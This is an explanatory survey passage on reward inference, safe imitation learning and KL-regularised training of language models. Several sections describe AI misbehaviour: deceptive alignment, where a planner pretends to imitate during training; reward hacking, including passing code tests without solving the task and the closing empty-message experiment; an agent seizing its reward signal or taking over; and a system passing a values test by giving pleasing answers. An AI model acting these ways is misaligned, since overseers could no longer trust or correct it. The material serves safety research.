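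In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the bounds at first put players in the wrong order. The player that Bayesian REX had trained on its most probable reward scored 401, but its bound was −370. A player that never released the ball had a bound of 1.0, slightly above a beginner's 0.5. The best demonstration had scored only 32 and never reached the top layers of bricks, so the rankings were consistent with hitting those bricks being bad.

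Brown and colleagues then added one run by each of these players, ranked the good one above all the demonstrations and the idle one below them, and repeated the inference:

| Player | True score | Mean before | Bound before | Mean after | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, partly trained | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained by Bayesian REX | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

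The vacuum example shows why so little evidence can be enough. If the owner ranks the 1,000 idle minutes below the run with 5 patches, the two sets of weights that reward running time become practically impossible. That leaves only the third set, so the idle policy's mean falls from 66.7 to −100.

The failure on Seaquest was more serious. The idle player scored zero but had a predicted mean of 2,472 and a bound of 843, while the best of the partly trained players had a bound of about 25. So nearly all the sampled reward functions rewarded doing nothing. Adding one ranking corrected this too, lowering the idle player's bound to −578, but only after someone had noticed that the idle player was a problem.

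The length of a run also distorted the method's estimates in other cases. In Space Invaders, a person who hid behind a barrier and never fired got a higher mean and a higher bound than one who shot only some of the aliens and scored 315. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each run, the order was correct. But equal lengths didn't always help. Over 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, the bound for a player trained on the inferred reward was 38, about twice the bound for a player trained on the true score, although the second player scored more than three times as much. A player trained on an inferred reward tends to exploit that reward's errors, and a bound based on the same inferred rewards may not reveal them.

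### What the guarantee depends on

The 95% is the probability that the bound holds according to the robot's belief. It matches how often the bound holds in reality only if the assumptions behind that belief are right, and in Seaquest they clearly weren't. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the random walk covers the possibilities well and the rankings are accurate.

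The features are probably the hardest of these to check. If none of the 64 features records noise, none of the 100,000 candidates will penalize running the vacuum at midnight, and drawing more samples won't fix that. The network also learns its features from the demonstrations, so the values it computes for a staircase that appears in none of them may be close to meaningless. Brown and colleagues leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

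The model of how people make comparisons can also be wrong. Bradley–Terry assumes that people judge a run by its total reward. An owner who mostly remembers how a run ended would rank some runs differently, and the method would treat the difference as evidence about her values. The Atari rankings came from the true score, so they contained no such errors.

The prior is another assumption. Brown and colleagues excluded every reward function that gives the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative total, because this helped when they trained new players. But sometimes the worst demonstration does more harm than good. The exclusion also makes it easier for a reward function to give points just for surviving, which may have contributed to the problem of idle players.

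Even a correct 5% bound doesn't measure how bad the worst 5% of cases are, which matters for safety. Suppose a policy is worth 10 under 96 of 100 sampled reward functions and −10,000 under the other four. The 5% bound is 10, but the average of the worst ten cases is −3,994, which is a much better warning. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies to maximise this kind of average, the *conditional value at risk*. But in its experiments, the policy that was best under the true reward did poorly on this measure because it went through states whose rewards were very uncertain. A cautious robot would avoid those states even though they are harmless, much as the first Breakout bound penalised a player for hitting unfamiliar bricks.

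The bound also applies to a policy's average over many runs, so the two cleaners who both average 10 points would count as equally safe. The designer also has to run the policy to get its feature totals. This is harmless in a video game, but a robot that might fall down the stairs needs a good simulator, or it could do damage during the evaluation.

### A driving test for values

A person who can judge outcomes herself could also examine the robot directly. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a kind of driving test, a short list of questions that tells aligned robots from misaligned ones. They call a policy π *ε-value aligned* if, in every state s,

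V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε.

Here V* is the most that any policy could achieve under the human's reward function, and V^π is what the robot's policy achieves. With ε = 0, the alignment is exact. The condition has to hold in every state, including the top of the stairs, so it is stricter than requiring a good average.

The test assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes an action that is best under some reward function. It also assumes that this reward function is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's. The human's values then imply inequalities that the robot's weights must satisfy. If action a is best for her in some state and action b isn't, the robot's weights must give a higher score to the features that follow from a than to those that follow from b. A robot whose weights satisfy all these inequalities is aligned, even if its weights differ from hers. Many of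 the inequalities follow from others, so the test needs to check only a few.

In one example, a robot crosses an island where the reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for each water square. Two questions are enough to test the robot's values. Does it prefer reaching the goal to visiting more ordinary squares, and does it prefer ordinary squares to water? Both answers must be a definite yes. Indifference counts as a fail because a robot with a reward of zero everywhere would have no preference between behaviours.

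If the tester can only ask which action the robot would take in a given state, she can't verify that the robot is exactly aligned, because a policy with some randomness might act differently the next time. Brown, Schneider and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the most revealing states to ask about. The resulting tests were often accurate, but they let some misaligned robots pass.

The paper proves that two queries can verify ε-value alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function, even if the actions, their effects and the discount factor change. Learning the robot's reward function, by contrast, takes a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. But the tester must be able to build any environment she likes and see the robot's complete optimal policy in it, so a single query can return an answer for millions of states.

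Most people can't write down their reward function, so Brown, Schneider and colleagues also generated tests from comparisons between pairs of driving manoeuvres. With a simulated tester, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one needed only six questions, selected from 100 comparisons. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy fell to 72%.

The test also relies on the robot's answers matching its behaviour. Assuming the robot is rational guarantees this, because the same reward function then determines both. But a system that had learned to give the answers people like could pass the test and then drive in a way that doesn't match its answers.

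### How many demonstrations are enough

Performance bounds can also tell a robot when it has seen enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far a policy falls short as

regret = (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^random),

where V^random is the value of acting at random. If the best policy earns 20 points, a random one 4 and the robot's 16, the regret is 4/16, or 25%. A percentage is easier to interpret than the arbitrary units of an inferred reward, so an owner can set a threshold in advance. The robot calculates its regret under each sampled reward function and stops collecting demonstrations when at least 95% of the results are below the threshold. To allow for the limited number of samples, it uses a slightly more pessimistic quantile than the sample itself gives.

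If a safe but mediocre policy already exists, the robot can instead keep learning until it is 95% sure of beating that policy by a chosen margin. This suits a vacuum robot that comes with a factory programme, since the owner can use the programme until the robot has learned something better.

In a grid of 25 squares, the bound on regret fell almost to zero after five or six demonstrated actions. Two older methods would need about 1.6 million and 3.7 million demonstrations to guarantee a regret of at most 10% on grids of this kind. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because much of the reduction comes from assuming a prior over reward functions. The older bounds need no such prior and depend on how precisely the expert's average behaviour can be estimated from the demonstrations.

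Trinh and colleagues also tested the method with 11 people, who taught a robot to cross a grid and to drive in a simple simulation. The method ended the teaching after they had demonstrated what to do in 22% of the states on the grid and 25% in the driving task. Two simpler stopping rules, one of which waited until the policy stopped changing, needed between 45% and 69%. Participants rated the policies learned with the method at least as highly as those learned with the simpler rules, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

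People needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, which picked states at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people chose informative examples, as the pedagogic model of Fisac and colleagues would predict. People also made mistakes in 14% of their demonstrations on the grid and 8% in the driving task. In simulations where no more than about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal, the robot wrongly decided that it had seen enough demonstrations less than 5% of the time.

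## An imitator that asks when unsure, and whether a faithful imitator would be safe

A robot that stops collecting demonstrations once it has seen enough may later face a situation that none of them covered, such as standing at the top of a staircase. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that never stops learning and needs no reward function. When it is unsure, it lets the demonstrator choose the action, and it does this less often as it learns.

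The imitator also has to learn without being able to restart. Earlier theory assumed that a learner can start afresh after each run, like a driving program that gets a new car whenever it crashes. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda drop that assumption, so the program has only one car. Another of their examples is a sales representative who emails potential clients, since a relationship with a client can't be restarted or simulated well enough to practise on.

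### Acting only where the models agree

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability. Each model is a policy that may depend on everything that has happened so far. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

It then ranks the models by probability and keeps a model if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that model and all those above it. Suppose α is 0.1 and four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. It keeps the second model, because 30/90 is about 0.33. It drops the third, because 9/99 is about 0.09, and also the fourth, because 1/100 is 0.01.

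Finally, the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and it asks the demonstrator with the probability left over:

| | Left | Right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Taking the minimum matters most for actions that the demonstrator would never take. Suppose the robot is at the top of the stairs, and two equally probable models give different chances that the owner would steer it down, one 0% and the other 5%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them and goes down 2.5% of the time. The cautious imitator stays where it is 95% of the time and asks 5% of the time. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an ordinary Bayesian imitator can't avoid this risk,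 because it lacks the information to rule such actions out in a new situation.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested their method on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. Each client wants four features, such as a Michelin star or vegetarian dishes, and wants each one either always, two thirds of the time or one third of the time. That makes 3¹² = 531,441 possible demonstrators. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't follow the right probabilities. Each run had about 12,300 requests, and the imitator asked the travel agent about 487 of them on average (4%). No client left in any of the 20 runs.

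### What the theorems guarantee

The first guarantee is that the demonstrator's true policy stays among the remaining models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is that policy's prior probability. If α is a thousandth of w, the imitator has at most a 0.1% chance of ever dropping the true policy.

The second guarantee concerns questions. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and A is the number of available actions, then

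E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ s, where s = A α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The sum runs over infinitely many steps, so it can stay finite only if the probability of asking shrinks towards zero. The total number of questions may still be infinite, but the expected number in the first t steps is at most t^(2/3) s^(1/3), which grows more slowly than t.

The safety guarantee starts from a limit on how much more likely the imitator is than the demonstrator to take an action. While the true policy is among the remaining models, the minimum probability they give an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's own. The imitator also asks with probability θₜ, and the demonstrator may then choose that action, so its total probability is at most 1 + θₜ times the demonstrator's. In the table, if the first model is the true one, the robot goes right with probability 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33, which is exactly 1.1 times the demonstrator's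 0.3.

These factors multiply over a run. If the robot has at most a 10% chance of asking at each of 20 steps, an accident is at most 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times as likely as with the demonstrator in charge. An event the demonstrator would never cause still has a probability of zero.

The general theorem is weaker because the limit on asking holds only on average, and a run that leads to an accident might involve far more questions than usual. Let p be the chance that a bad event happens within t steps if the demonstrator makes every choice. Let q be the chance that it happens with the imitator in charge *and* the true policy never leaves the remaining models. The proof shows that

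q × exp(−(t² s / q)^(1/3)) ≤ p,

provided that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The imitator's overall chance of causing the event is then at most q + α/w.

A small enough p forces q to be small, but the limit on q falls only about as fast as 1/(log(1/p))³. With two actions, w at 50% and α at 1%, the theorem does not restrict q after 100 steps unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰. The limit on the number of questions is also very loose. In the travel-agent test, with all the models equally likely at first and α set to 10⁻¹⁴, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the formula allows a question at every step for at least that many steps.

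The theorems therefore show that safe imitation without restarts is possible in principle, but they don't give numbers that an engineer could use. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on w disappointing and don't know whether a better proof could improve it. They suggest having the imitator watch the demonstrator for a while before it acts, which usually raises the probability it assigns to the true policy.

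### What the guarantee depends on

The most demanding assumption is that the true demonstrator is on the list. No computer model matches a real person exactly, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that the assumption will often fail. They think a close approximation would plausibly be enough, but they don't prove it. The designer must also set α well below w without knowing w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda can offer no general advice for estimating w.

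The condition that it makes no difference who chose the action can fail too. A client may write differently after learning that a program answers the emails, and an owner may pay less attention once the robot does most of the work. Someone must also be available to answer the imitator's questions, which is a problem for a car that needs a decision within half a second.

If the list contains every program that runs in time proportional to the length of its input, the method is computable but far too slow to be practical. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues say that how to approximate it with a usable algorithm is an open question. One candidate is an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks that defers to the demonstrator when its members disagree. Menda and colleagues had earlier found in an experiment that this made an imitator more robust. But networks trained on the same recordings can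 share a mistake, so they may all wrongly predict that the stairs are safe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

### Asking in unfamiliar places

An imitator can also decide when to ask without keeping probabilities for a list of models. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. An agent can avoid both if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of policies that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn.

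*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that also have to earn reward. It illustrates the problem with two unmarked doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low. An agent on its own can't tell them apart without trying one. The paper's agent asks a mentor when its situation is unlike any it has seen before, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar situations. As the run gets longer, both its average loss compared with the mentor and its rate of asking approach zero.

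Some earlier work judged an agent only on how well it did from wherever it had ended up, so an agent that had gone through the wrong door could count as perfect from then on. Plaut and colleagues use a stricter test, comparing the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and may have chosen the other door.

The main assumption is that knowledge carries over between similar situations. This requires a reliable measure of similarity, but a polished floor and a wet one may look alike to a camera. The agent may also need a very long time to learn. If n numbers describe a situation, the total loss after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the average loss per step falls to a tenth after 10⁴ steps with one number, but only after 10²² steps with ten.

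### Would a very capable imitator be safe?

These guarantees all compare the machine with a person, so they are only as good as the person's behaviour. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*) that this is good enough to rule out the worst outcome. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be imitating humans very badly in both respects. An advanced imitator should imitate them well, because training pushes it towards behaviour that nobody can distinguish from a human's.

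The argument covers extinction, not lesser harms, and it applies to systems trained only to imitate. Cohen and Hutter think it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who expects disaster from such a system, who must then justify each step of the story. They answer six opposing arguments. The two below both concern a planner that might develop inside the imitator.

### A planner that directs attention

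The first argument goes back to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. Predicting what a person will do can take a lot of thought, and no predictor can think about everything. To predict the next line of a proof, for example, it must decide whether to check the previous step or recall how this mathematician usually writes. Training should favour a predictor that makes such decisions well, so it may produce a component that directs attention with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources. Even if nobody gave this component a desire for power, it might, if capable enough, find that it could predict better by taking over more computers or by controlling the people whose behaviour it has to predict.

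Cohen and Hutter first reply that an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, while taking over the world is a long project. Their main reply is that the component would have no reason to look for a way to influence the world. In all its experience, its choices have affected only a computation that ends when the prediction comes out, so the simplest model of their consequences covers only that computation. A rival model, in which the choices also affect the outside world while the computation is running, fits the same experience but adds an effect that has never occurred. By Occam's razor, the component should ignore the rival model.

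A defender can object that the rival model needs no extra information, because anything that predicts people well must contain a description of the Earth, including the computer that runs the predictor. Cohen and Hutter answer that this description covers only what the computer actually does. A planner must also work out what would happen if it made choices that it won't make. To do that, it needs a link between each option and a change in a particular machine, which no description of the Earth supplies.

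The remaining dispute is about how much complexity the link adds. It may add little for a system trained on a lot of text about computers and AI, especially if recognising its own situation helps the system predict some of that text. The case for safety would then depend more on the reply about short-term goals. That reply is strong for a system that makes one prediction and stops, but weaker for one that runs for months and can influence what it later has to predict.

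### A planner that pretends

Hubinger and colleagues described the second possibility, *deceptive alignment*, in 2019. A neural network learns to imitate people through many small adjustments to its parameters, each of which makes a recorded human action more probable. Suppose two networks behave identically on every training example, so no training score can distinguish them. One only predicts what people do. The other contains a planner that has its own goal and has worked out that it is in training and that bad predictions will lead to changes in its parameters. The planner therefore lets the rest of the network imitate people until training ends, and pursues its own goal after deployment.

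Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples concerned agents trained for reward, so the argument needs adapting before it applies to imitators. They then make two objections. The planner would have to believe that the world continues after the next adjustment, and that the adjusted network will still be itself in some sense. Neither belief helps predict what a person will do now, so there is no reason for training to produce them.

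They also doubt that the planner could protect itself. During training, it is useful only for approving the imitating part's output, and a component that always answered "yes" would do that just as well. However cleverly the planner behaves, further training should repurpose its parameters for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. Cohen and Hutter compare this with a network that learns to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording. If training continues with pictures alone, the network gradually loses its ability to recognise artists.

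Cohen and Hutter don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network. The case is harder to make if the planner and the imitating part share parameters, although they think a more careful version still works. Someone defending the concern about deceptive alignment could add that a large network may have spare parameters, and that being able to plan helps it predict people who plan. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deceptive alignment *might* happen. Cohen and Hutter give reasons to think it unlikely in an imitator, but they don't show that it is impossible.

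The imitator that asks would offer some protection here that ordinary neural networks lack. Suppose its list includes a model that matches the demonstrator until next March and then does something terrible. No evidence before March can count against this model. But if the true policy is also among the remaining models and gives the terrible action a probability of zero, the minimum probability across those models is zero, so the imitator asks instead of taking that action.

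### No data on unprecedented power

The argument from history has a weakness even if the imitator contains no hidden planner. When Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of the article on a forum, a commenter objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been *able* to. We have no data on what people would do with that ability, and some would surely use it to rule everyone else. A faithful copy of those people might do the same.

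Grilo replied that most people lose interest in more wealth and power once they have plenty, and that people usually gain power slowly, so a sudden grab for it would be out of character. The commenter answered that the slow pace again reflects what people can do rather than what they want. The commenter's argument is stronger here, because the historical record fits both explanations.

The objection is weaker against the other half of Cohen and Hutter's case. Someone with total control would still have family and friends, and little reason to want everyone dead. So it is still reasonable to expect that an imitator wouldn't cause extinction, but much less reasonable to expect that it would never impose a tyranny.

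The risk also grows with the number of imitators. Suppose that 1% of people would seize power if they could, and that each imitator copies a person picked independently at random. If 1,000 imitators got the opportunity, the chance that at least one would take it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

A comment on the earlier forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* raised the broader worry that people, and so imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme circumstances. Asking for help doesn't remove this worry. An imitator with unprecedented power would be in an unfamiliar situation, so its models' predictions would probably differ and it would ask a person what to do. But that person would then hold the power, and we have no data on what they would do with it either.

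### Is imitation limited to human ability?

The commenter agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because they are unlikely to become powerful enough to take over. The same limit is a standard complaint about imitation, since a machine that copies people can't do better than people. Leike and colleagues listed this among its drawbacks in 2018, when they proposed learning reward functions from human feedback instead. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues warned that a predictive model asked for work beyond any human's ability may predict what an AI would produce. Both points are now mainly of historical interest for the strongest systems, because developers also train those systems for reward. They still matter for the safety argument, which covers only pure imitators.

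*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that the training task has no such limit. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a program that predicts the page from left to right has to factor the product, which is far harder. Similarly, someone who can predict exactly which mistakes another person will make must understand more than that person does.

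In a reply to the post, Paul Christiano agrees that a perfect predictor would be far more intelligent than a human, but doubts that we can learn much from this about real predictors. He imagines a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but a program can win a third of its games without doing anything impressive. Christiano thinks it is more useful to ask whether a model is capable because it copies the steps of human reasoning, or whether it uses other abilities to predict those steps.

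Even a predictor with hidden abilities would *act* only as well as the person it imitates. Another commenter gives the example of a model trained only on human chess games. It might need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict a world champion's moves, but it would still play like the champion and lose to a chess program. Asking it to continue a game that White is known to have won might produce better play, but the model could also satisfy that request by predicting blunders from Black.

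Steven Byrnes describes another limit, on learning, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He considers a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a textbook on the subject while its parameters stay fixed. He predicts that it couldn't go beyond the book. A human student's brain changes over weeks of study, so that a sentence about eigenvectors eventually makes sense to her, but the model has to make sense of it from scratch each time it produces a word, in a fixed number of processing steps. Byrnes thinks writing notes wouldn't help, because the notes would be as hard to understand as the textbook.

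One critic replies that the notes can carry results from one word to the next, which removes the limit on the number of steps, and that a model might learn to write explanations suited to itself. Nobody in the discussion had run the experiment. The critic also expects training for reward to help a model learn this skill, so *pure* imitation might still fall short even if the reply is correct.

Pure imitators could still exceed people in some ways, most simply in speed. A program that takes one minute to do an hour of human work does 180 eight-hour days of work in a single day. It can also run as thousands of copies, and it can learn from specialists in many fields, which gives it a combination of skills that no individual has.

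Combining the answers of many imitators can even improve accuracy. If a demonstrator answers a question correctly 70% of the time and otherwise makes random mistakes, a faithful copy is also right 70% of the time. A majority vote among three independent copies is right 78% of the time, and a vote among 101 copies is right more than 99.9% of the time. Voting doesn't correct a systematic bias, because the copies tend to make the same mistake.

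However, each of these advantages weakens the case for safety. Cohen and Hutter rely on the human limit when they discuss an imitator that continues a story about an AI taking over the world. They argue that the story wouldn't contain a working plan because the human author wouldn't know one. This is less reassuring if a million fast copies can work on the plan together, because no human has ever had such a workforce.

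Voting also changes the policy. Suppose a person turns left with probability 60% at each of 20 junctions. She has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of turning left every time, but a robot that follows the majority of many copies will almost certainly do so. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theorem covers an imitator that reproduces the demonstrator's probabilities, not one that always takes the most likely action.

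Inferring a reward function is the most direct way to outperform the demonstrations, and Bayesian REX used it to beat the best ones it was given in Atari games. But a machine that maximises an inferred reward may do things no human would do if they earn more reward. Cohen and Hutter believe that sufficiently capable agents of this kind that plan over the long term could well cause human extinction. They want regulators to restrict those agents without placing the same burden on imitators.

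## Language models: imitation first, then training for reward

Language models are the most widely used imitators, but developers no longer train the leading ones by imitation alone. They first train a network to predict human text, then to copy chosen answers, and finally to earn reward. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are probably safe covers only the first two stages.

### Two rounds of copying, then reward

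In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. This is behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. The demonstrators are all the people who wrote the text, including the careless and malicious ones. The resulting *base model* may continue a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists.

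Finished assistants still show traces of this stage. Anthropic recalls that its Claude model once promised to deliver snacks to some of the company's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. In the company's view, developers train assistants to be warm and conversational, but this explains only part of their human-like behaviour.

*Supervised fine-tuning* is a second round of cloning. Developers collect good answers to sample requests and train the network to predict them. The network copies any mistakes in those answers. When it writes an answer, it also has to continue from its own earlier words, which may contain errors that no demonstrator made.

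*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) infers what people want instead of copying what they do. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward function to these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This resembles Bayesian REX, but RLHF usually keeps one reward function instead of 100,000 samples, so it has no pessimistic estimate to expose an answer that only looks good. Some researchers would prefer an assistance game, in which the human acts alongside the machine instead of only supplying data by comparing answers.

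Developers also train current models with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass a set of tests. For these tasks, developers write the reward themselves instead of inferring it from people. The problem of the dirt-dumping vacuum robot then returns, since a model may find a way to pass the tests without solving the task.

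Reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a news report from December 2026, Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan compared several models' pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text, with their scores on an index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
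| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, and Kaplan attributes differences in capability between such models to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores below o1 and o3. Kaplan warns that flawed reward environments can train a model to pursue high scores.

### A penalty for leaving the imitative model

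A reward function learned from comparisons is most reliable for answers like the ones people compared. A model that searches for high scores may find quite different answers that the reward function overrates. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the imitative model. If π₀ is the imitative model and π the one in training, π should maximise

average reward − λ KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

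The sum runs over all possible answers y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how strongly, on average, an answer written by π indicates that π wrote it rather than π₀. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If π always gives the same answer and the imitative model π₀ gives that answer half the time, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.7 nats. If π₀ gives it once in a thousand cases, the divergence is about 6.9 nats, and if π₀ never gives it, the divergence is infinite.

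The best policy under this penalty is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / λ),

where r(y) is the reward. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this is a form of Bayesian updating, with the imitative model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the model would collapse onto the answers with the highest score.

Suppose the imitative model usually gives a plain answer, sometimes a helpful one and very rarely a strange one. The reward function correctly scores the first two at 0 and 1, but mistakenly gives the strange one 5. The trained model then answers as follows:

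| | Plain | Helpful | Strange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Trained with λ = 2 | 84% | 15% | 1% |
| Trained with λ = 1 | 68% | 20% | 11% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 4% | 3% | 93% |

A strong penalty keeps the mistake rare, but it also holds back the helpful answer.

The penalty can also cause problems during training if the cloned policy is overconfident. Such a policy assigns almost no probability to actions even slightly different from its usual one, so the penalty for them becomes enormous. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports an experiment with a clone whose average actions earned 60% of the best possible performance. Making the clone more confident without changing those averages slowed or prevented further learning.

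### Recovering the reward from the model

The formula for the best policy also works in reverse, which gives a simple kind of inverse reinforcement learning for language models:

r(y) = λ log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant.

In the row for λ = 1, the logarithms for the three answers are −0.28, 0.72 and 4.72. The helpful answer therefore earned 1 point more than the plain one, and the strange answer earned 5 points more than the plain one. An auditor with access to both models could discover the strange answer's inflated score even though the trained model gives that answer only 11% of the time.

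The constant can differ from one request to the next, so the auditor can compare two answers to the same request but can't tell which requests matter more. If training stopped early, the formula gives only the reward for which the model's current behaviour would be best. The auditor also can't tell from the formula whether the developers meant to reward the strange answer.

Developers could also use the formula to learn a reward from demonstrations, by comparing the base model with a copy fine-tuned on good answers. This reward favours whatever the writers of those answers do more often than people in general. But a model that maximises it under the same penalty is identical to the fine-tuned copy. Inferring the reward helps only if the developers weaken the penalty or use the reward somewhere else.

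### Close to the predictor but far from the person

Cohen and colleagues noted in 2025 that all the leading language models were reinforcement learners tied to an imitative model in this way. They summed up the idea as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". But the penalty measures the distance to a prediction of what a trusted person would do, and a policy can stay close to that prediction while acting very differently from the person.

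Suppose an owner never steers her robot down the stairs, but the predictor gives this a probability of 1%. The predictor still copies her very well, since KL(owner ‖ predictor) is only log(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats. A robot that goes down the stairs half the time has a divergence of 1.6 nats from the predictor, which may be within the limit, but its divergence from the owner is infinite because she never steers it there.

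Cloning does not reliably close this gap. It heavily penalises a predictor for giving too little probability to something the owner did, but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to something she would never do, as a careful predictor must in a new situation. A pure imitator would take such an action only rarely, while a reward-seeking agent can take it every time.

### Why more data hardly helps

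The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows how cheaply an agent can do this. It concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computer program as a possible model of the person, and that halves a program's starting probability for each extra bit of length. The predictor first learns from the actions of trusted people. An agent then takes over and maximises a reward, with a limit on its total KL divergence from the predictor over its whole lifetime. The argument goes as follows:

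1. Take any program that models the trusted people, and add an instruction to switch to a policy with nearly maximal reward as soon as a certain event happens.
2. Choose an event that is easy to describe and has never happened. The addition is then short, because it only has to describe the event, the reward function, a search for a good policy and a number that tells the search when to stop. Call its length Δ bits.
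3. The original program and the altered one have made identical predictions so far, so no data can count against the altered one. It stays at least 2^(−Δ) times as probable as the original.
4. When the event happens, the predictor therefore gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability to the policy with nearly maximal reward. The agent can switch to that policy completely, at a total cost of at most Δ bits.

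If Δ were 20, the altered programs would have about a millionth of the probability, and the agent would incur at most 20 bits, or 14 nats, by switching. It incurs this only once, however long it then follows the new policy. With a penalty of one point per nat, it would lose at most 14 points of total reward. If the new policy earned an extra 0.1 points per step, it would make up that loss within 140 steps.

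The bound doesn't depend on how safe the trusted people were or how long the predictor observed them. More data matters only because simple events stop being unprecedented once they have happened, and new ones keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

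The theorem matters for safety only if getting nearly maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that can get such a reward only by taking control of its own reward signal, and is capable enough to work this out. Nobody trains the idealised predictor, since it would take unlimited computation. But it represents extremely careful, open-minded prediction, so we shouldn't expect better prediction alone to remove the problem.

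Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance can make things worse. *Total variation distance* adds up the differences in probability, so a limit on it would let the agent move a little probability to the action with the highest reward, even if the trusted person never takes that action. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, *only* reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the imitative model gives zero probability.

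### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a real language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. The model continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent wrote the teacher's lines, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. A separate program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

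The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation instead of a penalty for each token. The researchers had tried a constant penalty, but either the agent learned nothing or, once it found a good strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

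With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student responded with empty messages, which each earned 0.5 because an empty reply counts as neutral. The conversation has a fixed length, so shorter turns leave room for more rewards, and the agent even switched from double to single line spacing. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. Later empty messages used almost none, because a base model that has just seen several empty messages assigns high probability to another.

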